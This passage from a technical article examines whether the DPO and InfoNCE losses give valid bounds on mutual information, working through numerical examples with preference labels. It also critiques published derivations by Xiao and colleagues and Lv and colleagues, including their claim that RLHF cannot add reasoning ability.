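Van den Oord and colleagues offered $\log K$ minus the InfoNCE loss as a lower bound on the mutual information between a context $c$ and its positive $x$:

$$I(x;c) \;\ge\; \log K - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}}$$

Their derivation used an approximation. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) gave the first proof without it. The bound holds for any critic, however bad, but only if the negatives are drawn in certain ways.

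### Where the proof needs independent negatives

A short proof, close to the one in *Decomposed Mutual Information Optimization for Generalized Context in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022), starts from a bound that David Barber and Felix Agakov published in 2003. Let $q(x\mid c)$ be any guess at the distribution $p(x\mid c)$. The KL divergence from the true distribution to the guess is never negative, so

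$$I(x;c) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{q(x\mid c)}{p(x)}\right]$$

InfoNCE supplies a particular guess. Let $w(x)$ be the softmax probability of candidate $x$ when it competes with the negatives $x_2,\dots,x_K$:

$$w(x) = \frac{e^{s(x,c)}}{e^{s(x,c)} + \sum_{j=2}^{K} e^{s(x_j,c)}}$$

If $x$ came from $p(x)$, as the negatives do, all $K$ candidates would be interchangeable. Their softmax probabilities sum to 1, so each would average $1/K$. This means that $q(x\mid c) = K\,p(x)\,\mathbb{E}_{x_2,\dots,x_K}[w(x)]$ sums to 1 over all $x$ and is a valid guess. Putting it into the Barber–Agakov bound gives

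$$I(x;c) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\log\big(K\,\mathbb{E}_{x_2,\dots,x_K}[w(x)]\big)\Big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log (K\,w(x))\big] = \log K - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{InfoNCE}}$$

where the second inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms.

The step of the proof where each probability averages $1/K$ requires independent negatives. If the negatives come from a distribution $p_-(x\mid c)$ that depends on the context, the same steps work with $p_-(x\mid c)$ in place of $p(x)$, but they bound the average KL divergence from $p(x\mid c)$ to $p_-(x\mid c)$ instead of the mutual information. This divergence measures how positives differ from negatives in a given context, not how much the context reveals about the positive.

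Even with proper negatives, the bound can be loose. In the two-coin example, the best possible loss with $K = 2$ is 0.509 nats, so the bound is 0.184 nats, half the true mutual information of 0.368 nats.

### Why the bound fails for prompts and responses

In DPO, the rejected response answers the same prompt as the preferred one, so it is not independent of the prompt. As a result, $\log 2$ minus the DPO loss is not in general a lower bound on the mutual information between prompts and responses. In a dataset with a single prompt, for example, this mutual information is zero because the prompt never varies. But if 80% of annotators prefer response A to response B, the lowest possible DPO loss is 0.500 nats, and $\log 2 - 0.500 = 0.193$, which is greater than zero.

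The problem also occurs in contrastive learning. Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019), in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning*, proved that with dependent samples the InfoNCE estimate is in general neither a lower nor an upper bound on the mutual information. They generated each batch of number pairs $(X, Y)$ by adding noise to a single random point, drawn anew for each batch. The estimates exceeded the true mutual information. From their covariances, we calculate that the true value is 0.020 nats, or 0.830 nats once the shared point is known. All the candidates in a batch share the point, just as both responses in a preference pair share the prompt.

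A loss can be useful without being a valid bound on mutual information. Tschannen and colleagues point out that van den Oord and colleagues' speech experiments worked well with negatives drawn from the same speaker, even though this breaks the assumption behind the proof of the bound.

### A bound that holds for preference pairs

The DPO loss does bound the information about which of two responses the judge preferred. Put each pair in random order by tossing a fair coin. Call the responses $Y_1$ and $Y_2$, and let $Z$ be 1 or 2 according to which one won (this $Z$ is a label, not the partition function). Without the responses, $Z$ is a coin toss with an entropy of $\log 2$, where entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable. Seeing the responses reduces the uncertainty:

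$$I(Z; Y_1, Y_2 \mid X) = \log 2 - H(Z \mid X, Y_1, Y_2)$$

where $H(Z\mid X,Y_1,Y_2)$ is the entropy that remains. DPO's guess at the label is

$$q(Z = 1 \mid x, y_1, y_2) = \sigma\big(\beta h(x,y_1) - \beta h(x,y_2)\big)$$

The average of $-\log q$ for the true label is exactly the DPO loss, whichever order the coin chose. A cross-entropy is never smaller than the entropy, so

$$I(Z; Y_1, Y_2 \mid X) \;\ge\; \log 2 - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}$$

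This is the Barber–Agakov bound again, with the label as $x$. Poole and colleagues note that one usually can't evaluate this bound because the entropy of $x$ is unknown. Here a coin toss determines the label, so its entropy is $\log 2$. The proof doesn't depend on where the responses came from, whether they are independent, or whether judges follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The information can never exceed $\log 2$, or one bit, because the label has only two values. The 170,000 labels in Anthropic's dialogues therefore hold at most 170,000 bits, about 21 kilobytes. Disagreement among annotators lowers the figure further. If every pair has the same level of agreement, the values are:

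| Annotators who prefer the more popular response | Lowest possible DPO loss (nats) | Information about the label (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.673 | 0.029 |
| 70% | 0.611 | 0.119 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.278 |
| 90% | 0.325 | 0.531 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

At 80% agreement, a comparison carries little more than a quarter of a bit.

The loss in this bound is an average over the population of pairs, so estimating it reliably requires pairs that the policy hasn't trained on. On training pairs with a single judgement each, the loss can fall towards zero, and the formula then approaches one bit however much annotators disagree. On held-out pairs, an overconfident policy can have a loss above $\log 2$, which makes the bound negative and therefore useless.

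Accuracy also gives a lower bound on the label information. If a scorer ranks a fraction $a$ of new pairs correctly, the label information is at least 1 bit minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $a$. Razin and colleagues' accuracies on UltraFeedback, 64.6% for implicit rewards and 75.2% for explicit ones, imply at least 0.06 and 0.19 bits. Both figures are about the same labels, so the data contain at least 0.19 bits per pair, and the implicit rewards did not capture some of it.

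InfoNCE has the same structure. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues, 2025) proved that with the best critic, $\log K$ minus the loss equals a $K$-way version of the Jensen–Shannon divergence. This divergence is the information that the candidates give about the position of the positive. A further inequality bounds this information above by $I(x;c)$, and only that inequality requires the negatives to come from $p(x)$. Only the result about position information applies to DPO.

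Ryu and colleagues also show how much the further inequality weakens the bound. If the true information given a context is 2 bits, the InfoNCE bound can reach at most 1.19 bits with four candidates and 1.93 with 64. Their formula gives at most 0.68 bits with two candidates, so a pairwise loss would fall well short of the one-bit ceiling even with proper negatives.

### Fixed information and learned information

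With a fixed dataset, the label information doesn't depend on the policy. The people and models who wrote the responses and the judges who labelled them determined the joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels before training began. The policy appears only in the guess $q$:

$$I(Z; Y_1, Y_2 \mid X) = \underbrace{\log 2 - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}}_{\text{estimate}} \;+\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(Z\mid X,Y_1,Y_2)\,\|\,q\big)\Big]}_{\text{error of the policy's guess}}$$

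Training shifts the split between the two terms and leaves the total unchanged. For pairs with 80% agreement:

| Margin in implicit reward | DPO loss (nats) | Estimate (nats) | True information (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (start of training) | 0.693 | 0 | 0.193 |
| 0.3 | 0.614 | 0.079 | 0.193 |
| 1.386 (optimum) | 0.500 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| 3 (overconfident) | 0.649 | 0.045 | 0.193 |

Xiao et al. and Lv et al. both claim, in different forms, that DPO maximises mutual information. This can't be literally true of the label information in a fixed dataset, because training doesn't change that information.

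In representation learning, an encoder produces one or both of the variables. If it gives every image the same vector, the vectors have zero mutual information with the images, and training can increase it. Poole and colleagues describe training the encoder to increase a lower bound on the mutual information, which can also increase the true value. In DPO, the policy is the critic, and no encoder changes the text of the responses.

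Even with an encoder, the InfoNCE estimate can rise while the true mutual information stays constant. Tschannen and colleagues cut images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves and trained an encoder for each half to maximise the estimate. The encoders were invertible networks, which lose no information, so the mutual information between the two encodings was the same regardless of their parameters. During training, the estimate rose, and so did the accuracy of a linear classifier that predicted the digit from the encoding of the top half.

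Something other than the amount of information must therefore have improved. In a further test, the researchers trained an invertible encoder against a classifier, and the encoder's features were worse than raw pixels although they contained exactly as much information. As with the invertible encoders, training with DPO on fixed data may make the policy much better, but an increase in label information can't be the reason.

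### One response or two

How much a label can tell us depends on what we see with it. Take the earlier example of three equally likely responses with rewards of 0, 1 and 3. When the two draws are the same response, the label is a coin toss and carries nothing. The three other combinations carry 0.111 nats (rewards 0 and 1), 0.502 (0 and 3) and 0.328 (1 and 3), and each comes up in two of the nine equally likely draws. The average is

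$$\tfrac{2}{9}\,(0.111 + 0.502 + 0.328) = 0.209 \text{ nats}$$

Now show someone only one response, picked at random from the pair, and ask whether it won. Let $C$ be this label. Its information is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the winners and the losers, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their equal mixture. With the average win rates of 0.272, 0.450 and 0.778, the remaining entropies are 0.585, 0.688 and 0.530, so

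$$I(Y;C\mid X) = 0.693 - \tfrac{1}{3}(0.585 + 0.688 + 0.530) = 0.092 \text{ nats}$$

The second response adds 0.117 nats, more than it carries by itself, because a response's chance of winning depends on its opponent.

| What one sees | Information about the label (nats) | In bits |
|---|---|---|
| Both responses, original pairs | 0.209 | 0.302 |
| Both responses, losers shuffled between pairs | 0.168 | 0.243 |
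| One response | 0.092 | 0.133 |

Shuffling doesn't change the information in a single response. The DPO loss on the original pairs can fall to 0.484 nats, so $\log 2$ minus the loss can reach 0.209 nats, more than twice that information. The DPO loss therefore gives no lower bound on $I(Y;C\mid X)$, the quantity in Xiao and colleagues' claim.

### Responses from the current policy

Some developers sample new responses from the policy as it trains and have a judge label pairs of them. The distribution of the pairs then depends on $\theta$, so training can change the label information but won't necessarily increase it.

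In the three-response example with a uniform reference policy, the RLHF solution at $\beta = 1$ gives the responses probabilities of 4%, 11% and 84%. Two draws from this policy are usually the same response. By our calculation, the label information per comparison falls from 0.209 to 0.100 nats, less than half its starting value, because the policy has improved. The information can also rise if the policy starts out writing almost only the worst response, since its pairs are uninformative at first and become more informative once it learns to write something better.

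Here it is at least possible to maximise the information, but doing so produces a bad policy. In the example, the maximum is 0.251 nats, and the policy that reaches it gives half its probability to the best response and half to the worst, which makes the judge's choices as predictable as possible. This policy's average reward is 1.5, compared with 2.65 for the RLHF solution.

DPO doesn't optimize for this maximum, even with fresh responses, because its gradient has no term for the effect of $\theta$ on which responses are sampled. Each update improves the label predictions for the current pairs, and the next batch then comes from a slightly different distribution, with its own amount of information.

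### How well can anyone estimate mutual information?

The general results are discouraging, but they mostly concern amounts of mutual information much larger than one bit. Poole and colleagues compared several lower bounds on problems with known answers and found that none had both low bias and low variance when the mutual information was large and the batch was small. InfoNCE had low variance, but its estimates levelled off at the logarithm of the batch size.

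The alternatives fluctuate. One is the NWJ bound, named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan, which has no $\log K$ ceiling. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proved that its estimate has a variance of at least

$$\frac{e^{I} - 1}{n}$$

where $I$ is the true information in nats and $n$ is the number of samples from the independent distribution, even if the critic is perfect. With $I = 10$ and $n = 64$, the standard deviation is at least 18.5 nats, nearly twice the quantity itself. For MINE, a neural estimator built on the Donsker–Varadhan bound, they proved a similar limit for large $n$. InfoNCE avoids the variance but needs at least $e^I$ samples, here about 22,000, to avoid a large bias. Song and Ermon also checked whether estimators respect basic properties of mutual information, such as doubling when the data consist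 of two independent copies. On images, none of the estimators they considered passed every check.

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that a similar limit applies to any method that turns $N$ samples into a lower bound that is correct with 99% probability for every possible distribution. For $N \ge 50$, the method's output is at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats with at least 96% probability, however large the true mutual information is. For 64,000 samples, the limit is about 27 nats. Certifying 100 nats would take more than $10^{20}$ samples. The reason is similar to the birthday problem. If a variable has many more than $N^2$ roughly equally likely values, a sample of $N$ probably contains no repeats, so it looks the same whether the number of values is merely large or astronomical.

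These limits matter for the information between prompts and responses, which can be far more than a few nats. They hardly matter for preference labels, where the estimate is an ordinary average of the loss on new pairs. At 80% agreement and with the optimal policy, 10,000 pairs give a standard error of about 0.006 nats on a true value of 0.193. The remaining error comes from the policy's imperfect predictions, and more test pairs don't reduce it.

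A language model computes $p(y\mid x)$ exactly for its own output, so the mutual information between prompts and responses can be bounded without a trained critic or preference labels. Poole and colleagues give two bounds for this case. Both divide each response's probability under its own prompt by its average probability over $K$ prompts, then average the log of that ratio over responses. The result is a lower bound, which can't exceed $\log K$, if the $K$ prompts include the response's own, and an upper bound if that prompt is left out. When $p(y\mid x)$ is unknown, McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating two entropies with trained models and subtracting one from the other. This worked better than the lower bounds in their synthetic tests, but the difference is not guaranteed to be a bound in either direction.

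The theorem covers only methods that must work for every distribution, so progress since 2025 has come largely from adding assumptions. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) shows that neural estimators can be reliable if the dependence between the variables has a low-dimensional form. On synthetic data with 500 dimensions, as few as 256 samples were enough. *Mutual Information in High-Dimensional Neural Coding* (2026) assumes that neurons respond independently given the stimulus, and applies its estimator to recordings of up to 10,000 neurons. The equivalent assumption for text, that the words of a response are independent given the prompt, is plainly false.

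Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared nearest-neighbour methods, critics such as InfoNCE and MINE, and an estimator based on diffusion models. Each type did best on some problems. The diffusion-based type has no theoretical ceiling at high information, but they still list exponential growth in the required sample size among the fundamental barriers.

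Ryu and colleagues changed InfoNCE itself. Its critic learns the density ratio only up to an unknown factor for each context, so averaging the logarithm of the learned ratio doesn't give the mutual information. They added the answer "none of these is the positive" to the classification task, along with some batches for which it is correct. This determines the unknown factor, and the resulting estimates were the most accurate in their tests. However, the change did not improve the features in their representation-learning experiments. It also doesn't work for ordinary preference data, because every pair has a winner and "none of these" would never be correct.

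## Do the published derivations from mutual information hold?

The two main derivations don't hold as written. Xiao and colleagues start from the mutual information between a response and its label, and Lv and colleagues start from the mutual information between two policies. Both reach the DPO loss only by changing the sampling or the critic partway through. Some of their steps are sound, and a correct derivation can reuse them.

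### Information between a response and its label

Xiao and colleagues target $I(Y;C\mid X)$, the mutual information between a single response $Y$ and its label $C$ (1 for preferred, 0 for rejected), given the prompt $X$.

This quantity is well defined. Every pair has one winner and one loser, so a response picked at random from the pair is equally likely to have either label. If both responses come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the picked response also follows $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. If responses and labels were independent, their joint distribution would therefore be the product of the marginals, $\frac{1}{2}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$.

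The derivation has three steps. First comes an InfoNCE bound, in which the positive $(y,c)$ is drawn from the true joint distribution and each negative $(y_j,c_j)$ from the product of the marginals:

$$I(Y;C\mid X) \;\ge\; \sup_f\; \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{f(y,c)}}{e^{f(y,c)}+\sum_j e^{f(y_j,c_j)}}\right]$$

(The paper has a sum over samples in place of the average.) Next, Xiao and colleagues take the preferred response as the positive and the rejected response as the only negative, which gives the loss

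$$-\log\frac{e^{f(y_w,1)}}{e^{f(y_w,1)}+e^{f(y_l,0)}}$$

The last step takes $f = \beta h(x,y)$ as the critic, and the DPO loss follows from the sigmoid–softmax identity. The algebra is correct, but there is a problem with how this step fits with the other two.

### Both responses come from the joint distribution

Xiao and colleagues state that $y_l$ comes from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, with a label drawn independently. The bound requires this distribution, but preference pairs don't follow it. The rejected response lost a comparison and always has the label 0, so $(y_l, 0)$ is a true response–label pair, just like $(y_w, 1)$. If the response and label were drawn independently, the response would often be good, and the label would be "preferred" half the time. In the example with three equally likely responses and rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the best response makes up 33% of the draws from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$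 but only 15% of the rejected responses.

This invalidates the bound. The positive always has label 1 and the negative label 0, so a critic can identify the positive from the label alone. With $f(y,c) = 10c$, the loss is 0.00005 nats for every pair of responses. If the judges tossed coins, the labels would carry no information about the responses, yet $\log 2$ minus the loss would still be 0.693 nats.

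### The critic ignores the label

This problem can't arise with DPO's critic because the critic doesn't use the label. Xiao and colleagues write the critic as a function of $c$, but $c$ does not appear on the other side of their formula.

Correct sampling exposes the opposite problem. Draw one response–label pair from the joint distribution and another from the product of the marginals. If we ignore the labels, both responses are draws from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so their scores $g$ and $g'$ are interchangeable. The average loss is then

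$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(g-g') - \log\sigma(g'-g)\big] \;\ge\; \log 2$$

because $\sigma(d)\,\sigma(-d)$ is never more than one quarter. A critic that ignores the label can therefore never certify any dependence between responses and labels, however well it ranks the responses. In the three-response example, we calculate that the true rewards, used as scores, give a loss of 1.006 nats and an estimate of −0.313. The best such critic gives every response the same score and reaches exactly zero.

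A label-blind critic does learn something under one reading, in which every positive is a preferred response and every negative is a fresh draw from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Then $\log 2$ minus the loss is a lower bound on the KL divergence from the preferred responses to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. In the example, that divergence is 0.087 nats. The same divergence for the rejected responses is 0.097 nats, and $I(Y;C\mid X)$ is the average of the two, 0.092. But a preference dataset doesn't contain these fresh draws, and adding them would change the loss.

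### The missing log 2

The first inequality also lacks the $\log K$ term of the InfoNCE bound. Without it, the right-hand side is the average logarithm of a probability, which is never positive. Mutual information is never negative, so the inequality holds for any data and critic and doesn't indicate how large the mutual information is.

Restoring the term makes the claim nontrivial but false for preference pairs. In the three-response example, the supposed lower bound reaches 0.209 nats, but the mutual information for a single response is only 0.092 nats.

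A valid bound on $I(Y;C\mid X)$ comes from a classifier that sees one response at a time and gives it a probability $\sigma(s(x,y))$ of being preferred. Its loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(s(x,y_w)) - \log\sigma(-s(x,y_l))\big]$$

and $\log 2$ minus this loss is a lower bound for any score $s$. With the best score, which is the log-odds of a response's average win rate, the bound equals 0.092 nats in the example.

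This classifier is not DPO, because it compares each response with a fixed threshold instead of with the other response in the pair. If the preferred response scores 1 and the rejected one scores −2, the pairwise loss is 0.049 nats and the classifier's loss is 0.220. If both scores rise by 10, the pairwise loss stays the same but the classifier's loss rises to 4.0, because it now labels the rejected response as preferred with near certainty. The information that Xiao and colleagues chose therefore leads to a usable loss for preference data, but not to the loss they wanted to explain.

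### Information between two policies

Lv and colleagues assume that preferred responses come from one language model, $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$, and rejected responses from another, $\pi_{\mathrm{rejection}}$. Each is a reweighted version of the reference policy. For the preferred responses, they write

$$\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\alpha r(x,y)}$$

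where $\alpha$ multiplies the reward. Training is supposed to maximise $I(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\mathrm{chosen}})$ and minimise $I(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\mathrm{rejection}})$.

Their tool is the Donsker–Varadhan bound. For any distributions $P$ and $Q$ and any function $T$ (the critic),

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{T}\big]$$

with equality when $T$ is $\log(P/Q)$ plus a constant. If $P$ is the joint distribution of two variables and $Q$ is the product of their marginals, the left-hand side is their mutual information. MINE uses a neural network as $T$.

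In its strongest form, the argument goes like this:

1. Apply the bound to $I(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\mathrm{chosen}})$, with an average of $e^T$ over responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ in the second term.
2. Add the average of $e^T$ over responses from $\pi_{\mathrm{rejection}}$ inside the logarithm. This can only lower the right-hand side, so the bound stays valid.
3. Estimate each average from a single response. The result is $T_w - \log(e^{T_w} + e^{T_l})$, which equals $\log\sigma(T_w - T_l)$.
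4. Choose $T = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}})$, and argue that it is proportional to the log-ratio $h$.

Adding the second average would be valid if the starting point were valid. But the starting point, the single-response estimate and the choice of critic all have problems.

### Which joint distribution?

Mutual information is defined for random variables, but a policy is a probability distribution, so $I(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\mathrm{chosen}})$ is undefined until someone specifies how to draw a pair of samples.

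The natural choice is to pick a prompt and draw one response from each policy. The responses are independent given the prompt, so they can depend on each other only through it. If there is only one prompt, their mutual information is therefore zero for every policy.

With many prompts, the mutual information can be positive, but maximising it is not imitation learning, contrary to Lv and colleagues' claim. Reversibly recoding a variable does not change its mutual information with another, so a policy that wrote every preferred response backwards would share exactly as much information with $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ as one that wrote them normally.

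The two goals can also conflict. Suppose two equally likely prompts are on different topics, and all their preferred and rejected responses stay on topic. If the policy goes from ignoring the prompt to answering on topic, its mutual information with $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ rises from 0 to 1 bit, and so does its mutual information with $\pi_{\mathrm{rejection}}$. Lv and colleagues argue that raising one must lower the other, because the gradients of their two estimates point in opposite directions. The gradients do so because the estimates are $\log\sigma(\Delta)$ and $\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ for a score gap $\Delta$. This would hold for any two scores, so it doesn't show how the mutual information itself changes.

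An appendix to the preprint specifies a different sampling scheme. The "joint" draw is a prompt from the dataset and a response from $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$. The "product" draw is the same prompt and a response from $\bar\pi$, the equal mixture of $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{rejection}}$. No response comes from the policy in training, which, in the appendix's words, "appears only as a marginal over the prompt". With these draws, the Donsker–Varadhan bound is a bound on

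$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

This is a KL divergence between two distributions over responses, but it isn't the mutual information between two policies, and training can't change it because it doesn't depend on $\theta$. When both responses come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the mixture $\bar\pi$ is $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the divergence in the three-response example is again 0.087 nats. Averaging it with its counterpart for rejected responses gives Xiao and colleagues' $I(Y;C\mid X)$, so the two papers use closely related quantities despite their different terminology.

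Since $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ makes up half of $\bar\pi$, the ratio $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}/\bar\pi$ can't exceed 2, and the divergence can't exceed $\log 2$. The derivation then subtracts $\log 2$, so the final bound is never positive, even with a perfect critic. In the example it is −0.606 nats. The limit of 2 also undermines one of the appendix's reasons for avoiding the best critic, that this ratio can be "extremely heavy-tailed".

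The version that Lv and colleagues submitted to ICLR 2026 omits both sampling definitions. The passage still begins "Under these measures", but the appendix no longer defines any measures.

### Replacing the preferred model with the reference policy

DPO's score compares $\pi_\theta$ with $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, while Lv and colleagues' critic compares it with $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$. To get from one to the other, they set the reward in the definition of $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ equal to $\beta(h + \log Z)$, the implicit reward of the policy in training. The critic then becomes

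$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}(y\mid x)} = (1-\alpha\beta)\,\big[h(x,y) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

The algebra is correct, but the argument is circular. The reward that defines $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ describes the judges and doesn't depend on $\theta$. The implicit reward equals it only if training has already succeeded.

We can see the failure at the first step of training, when $\pi_\theta = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $h$ is zero for every response. The original critic is then $\log Z - \alpha r$. With $\alpha = 1$ and the three equally likely responses, its values are 2.07, 1.07 and −0.93, so it ranks the responses backwards, with the best getting the lowest score. The critic therefore can't be proportional to $h$.

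Lv and colleagues also use the same factor, $1-\alpha\beta$, in the critics for the chosen and rejected responses, which is valid only if $\pi_{\mathrm{rejection}}$ and $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ are the same distribution. If $\pi_{\mathrm{rejection}}$ favours low rewards, through $e^{-\alpha r}$, its factor is $1+\alpha\beta$. With $\alpha\beta = 0.5$, the loss would then compare $0.5\,h(x,y_w)$ with $1.5\,h(x,y_l)$, plus a constant that no longer cancels.

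### The exact bound gives supervised fine-tuning

Suppose we skip the replacement argument and simply choose $T = h$, which is DPO's score with $\beta = 1$. If both responses come from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, then $\bar\pi = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $e^h$ averages exactly 1 over its responses. The second term of the bound is therefore $-\log 2$ for every policy, and the objective reduces to

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

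Maximising this is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so the rejected ones have no influence. In the three-response example, the resulting policy gives the best response a probability of 52%, which is its share of the preferred responses, while DPO on the original pairs gives it 84%.

In this derivation, the contrastive part of DPO's loss, which pushes down the rejected response, must therefore come entirely from estimating the averages from a single pair. An average over the whole population is constant, but training can reduce the single-pair sum $e^{h(x,y_w)} + e^{h(x,y_l)}$ by lowering $h(x,y_l)$.

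The approximation also makes the estimate too high, because the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average, and here the logarithm has a minus sign. In the example, the exact bound peaks at −0.606 nats, but the single-pair version reaches −0.484. The single-pair version is still a lower bound on mutual information, but only trivially, because it is negative and mutual information cannot be.

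Lv and colleagues also derive the RLHF objective from the same bound. They keep the learned reward as $T$ in the first term but replace it with the log-ratio in the second, although Donsker–Varadhan requires the same function in both. The second term now averages over responses from $\pi_\theta$ as well, whereas in the appendix on sampling, $\pi_\theta$ supplied only prompts.

### Can preference training add reasoning ability?

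Lv and colleagues conclude from their framework that RLHF does not inherently encourage reasoning abilities beyond those of the base model (the model before preference training). They say a model has the capacity to answer a question if it gives the correct answer a non-zero probability. Since $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ is a reweighting of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, any answer with zero probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ also has zero probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$, so a policy that matches $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ can't produce it.

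This argument follows in one line from the formula for the RLHF solution. It uses only the support of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the set of responses with non-zero probability, and does not involve mutual information.

It also almost never applies, because a language model computes token probabilities with a softmax, which gives every token a positive probability when the scores are finite. Every response the vocabulary can express therefore has some probability, unless the developer cuts off unlikely tokens during sampling. By this definition, even an untrained network has the capacity to answer any question whose answer fits within its length limit.

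The RLHF solution can also make a very unlikely answer common. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of one in a billion under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and a reward of 2, and every other answer has a reward of 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the correct answer's weight grows by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. The model then gives that answer 33% of the time, which most people would call a new ability.

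The ICLR submission replaces the corollary with two theorems about what Lv and colleagues call starvation. The first is that if $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ gives an answer zero probability, the gradient of the Donsker–Varadhan estimate can't change that answer's probability. They anticipate the objection about the softmax with a second theorem, which limits the gradient's effect on the answer's log-probability to a constant times the answer's current probability, so the training signal shrinks as the probability does.

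The proof of the second theorem still assumes that $\pi_{\mathrm{chosen}}$ gives the answer a probability of exactly zero, which can't happen with a softmax reference policy. The theorem is really about answers that never appear among the preferred responses.

The conclusion is false for a response that does appear there. In a simple model with one adjustable score per response and a softmax over the responses, the normalising sum cancels in $\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)$. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to the preferred response's score is therefore $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios. At the start of training this is $-\beta/2$, whether the response has a probability of 50% or one in a billion.

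The proof also covers the case where the critic is a separately trained reward model, and the gradient in that case is zero. Because the estimate doesn't contain the policy, the gradient is zero for every answer, including likely ones. This can't explain why reinforcement learning has difficulty with rare answers in particular.

Sampling gives a simpler explanation. Reinforcement learning gets feedback only on responses that the policy produces, so if the correct answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a batch of 64 samples includes it 0.6% of the time. DPO on a fixed dataset, such as the UltraFeedback pairs on which Lv and colleagues trained, can use a correct answer that the policy rarely produces, because another model or a person may have written it.

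The claim about reasoning may still be right as an observation about current training methods. Lv and colleagues cite 2025 experiments by Yue and colleagues, who found that the reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning lies largely within what the base model already samples. The derivation adds nothing to that evidence, which has to be judged separately. Yet the abstract of the paper's ICML 2026 version, *The Secret Engine Behind RLHF*, repeats the broader claim that the mutual-information view helps explain why RLHF may not add reasoning ability.

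### One loss with two opposite faults

The two papers also disagree about what kind of estimator DPO is:

| | Xiao and colleagues | Lv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Information between | A response and its label | Two policies |
| Estimator behind DPO | InfoNCE | Donsker–Varadhan (MINE) |
| Known fault of that estimator | High bias when information is large | High variance when information is large |
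| Proposed replacement | NWJ | Jensen–Shannon |
| Variance of the replacement | High when information is large | Low |

Both groups want to replace the same loss to stop the preferred response from losing probability. Xiao and colleagues exchange a low-variance estimator for a high-variance one, while Lv and colleagues exchange what they regard as a high-variance estimator for a more stable one. At most one of these diagnoses of the original loss can be right.

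DPO has the form of InfoNCE. The preferred response appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the quantity inside the logarithm is a probability and the objective can't go above zero. A Donsker–Varadhan estimate with one independent sample in the second term would be $T_w - T_l$, which has no upper bound. Lv and colleagues blur this distinction by labeling their pairwise estimates "DV / InfoNCE" and by attributing to MINE the $\log K$ upper bound that belongs to InfoNCE.

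To support their diagnosis, Lv and colleagues compared MINE with the Jensen–Shannon estimator on pairs of correlated Gaussian variables, using one negative sample. The Jensen–Shannon estimator had much lower gradient variance, although it wasn't consistently more accurate. This result doesn't carry over easily to preference labels, where the information is at most $\log 2$ and the high variance these estimators are known for hardly arises. Song and Ermon's lower bound on the variance of NWJ, $(e^I-1)/n$, is then at most $1/n$. With 64 samples, the bound corresponds to a standard deviation of at most 0.125 nats, compared with more than 18 nats when the true information is 10 nats.

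Choosing other variables can even change the goal from maximising mutual information to minimising it. *Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (2025) also builds a DPO-style method on mutual information, but penalises the information between prompts and responses.

### A derivation that works

We can repair Xiao and colleagues' argument by exchanging the roles of responses and labels. The randomly ordered pair $(y_1, y_2)$ becomes the context, and the candidates are the two possible labels, $z = 1$ and $z = 2$, where $z$ names the winner. As the critic, take the score of the response that the label names:

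$$f(x, y_1, y_2, z) = \beta\,h(x, y_z)$$

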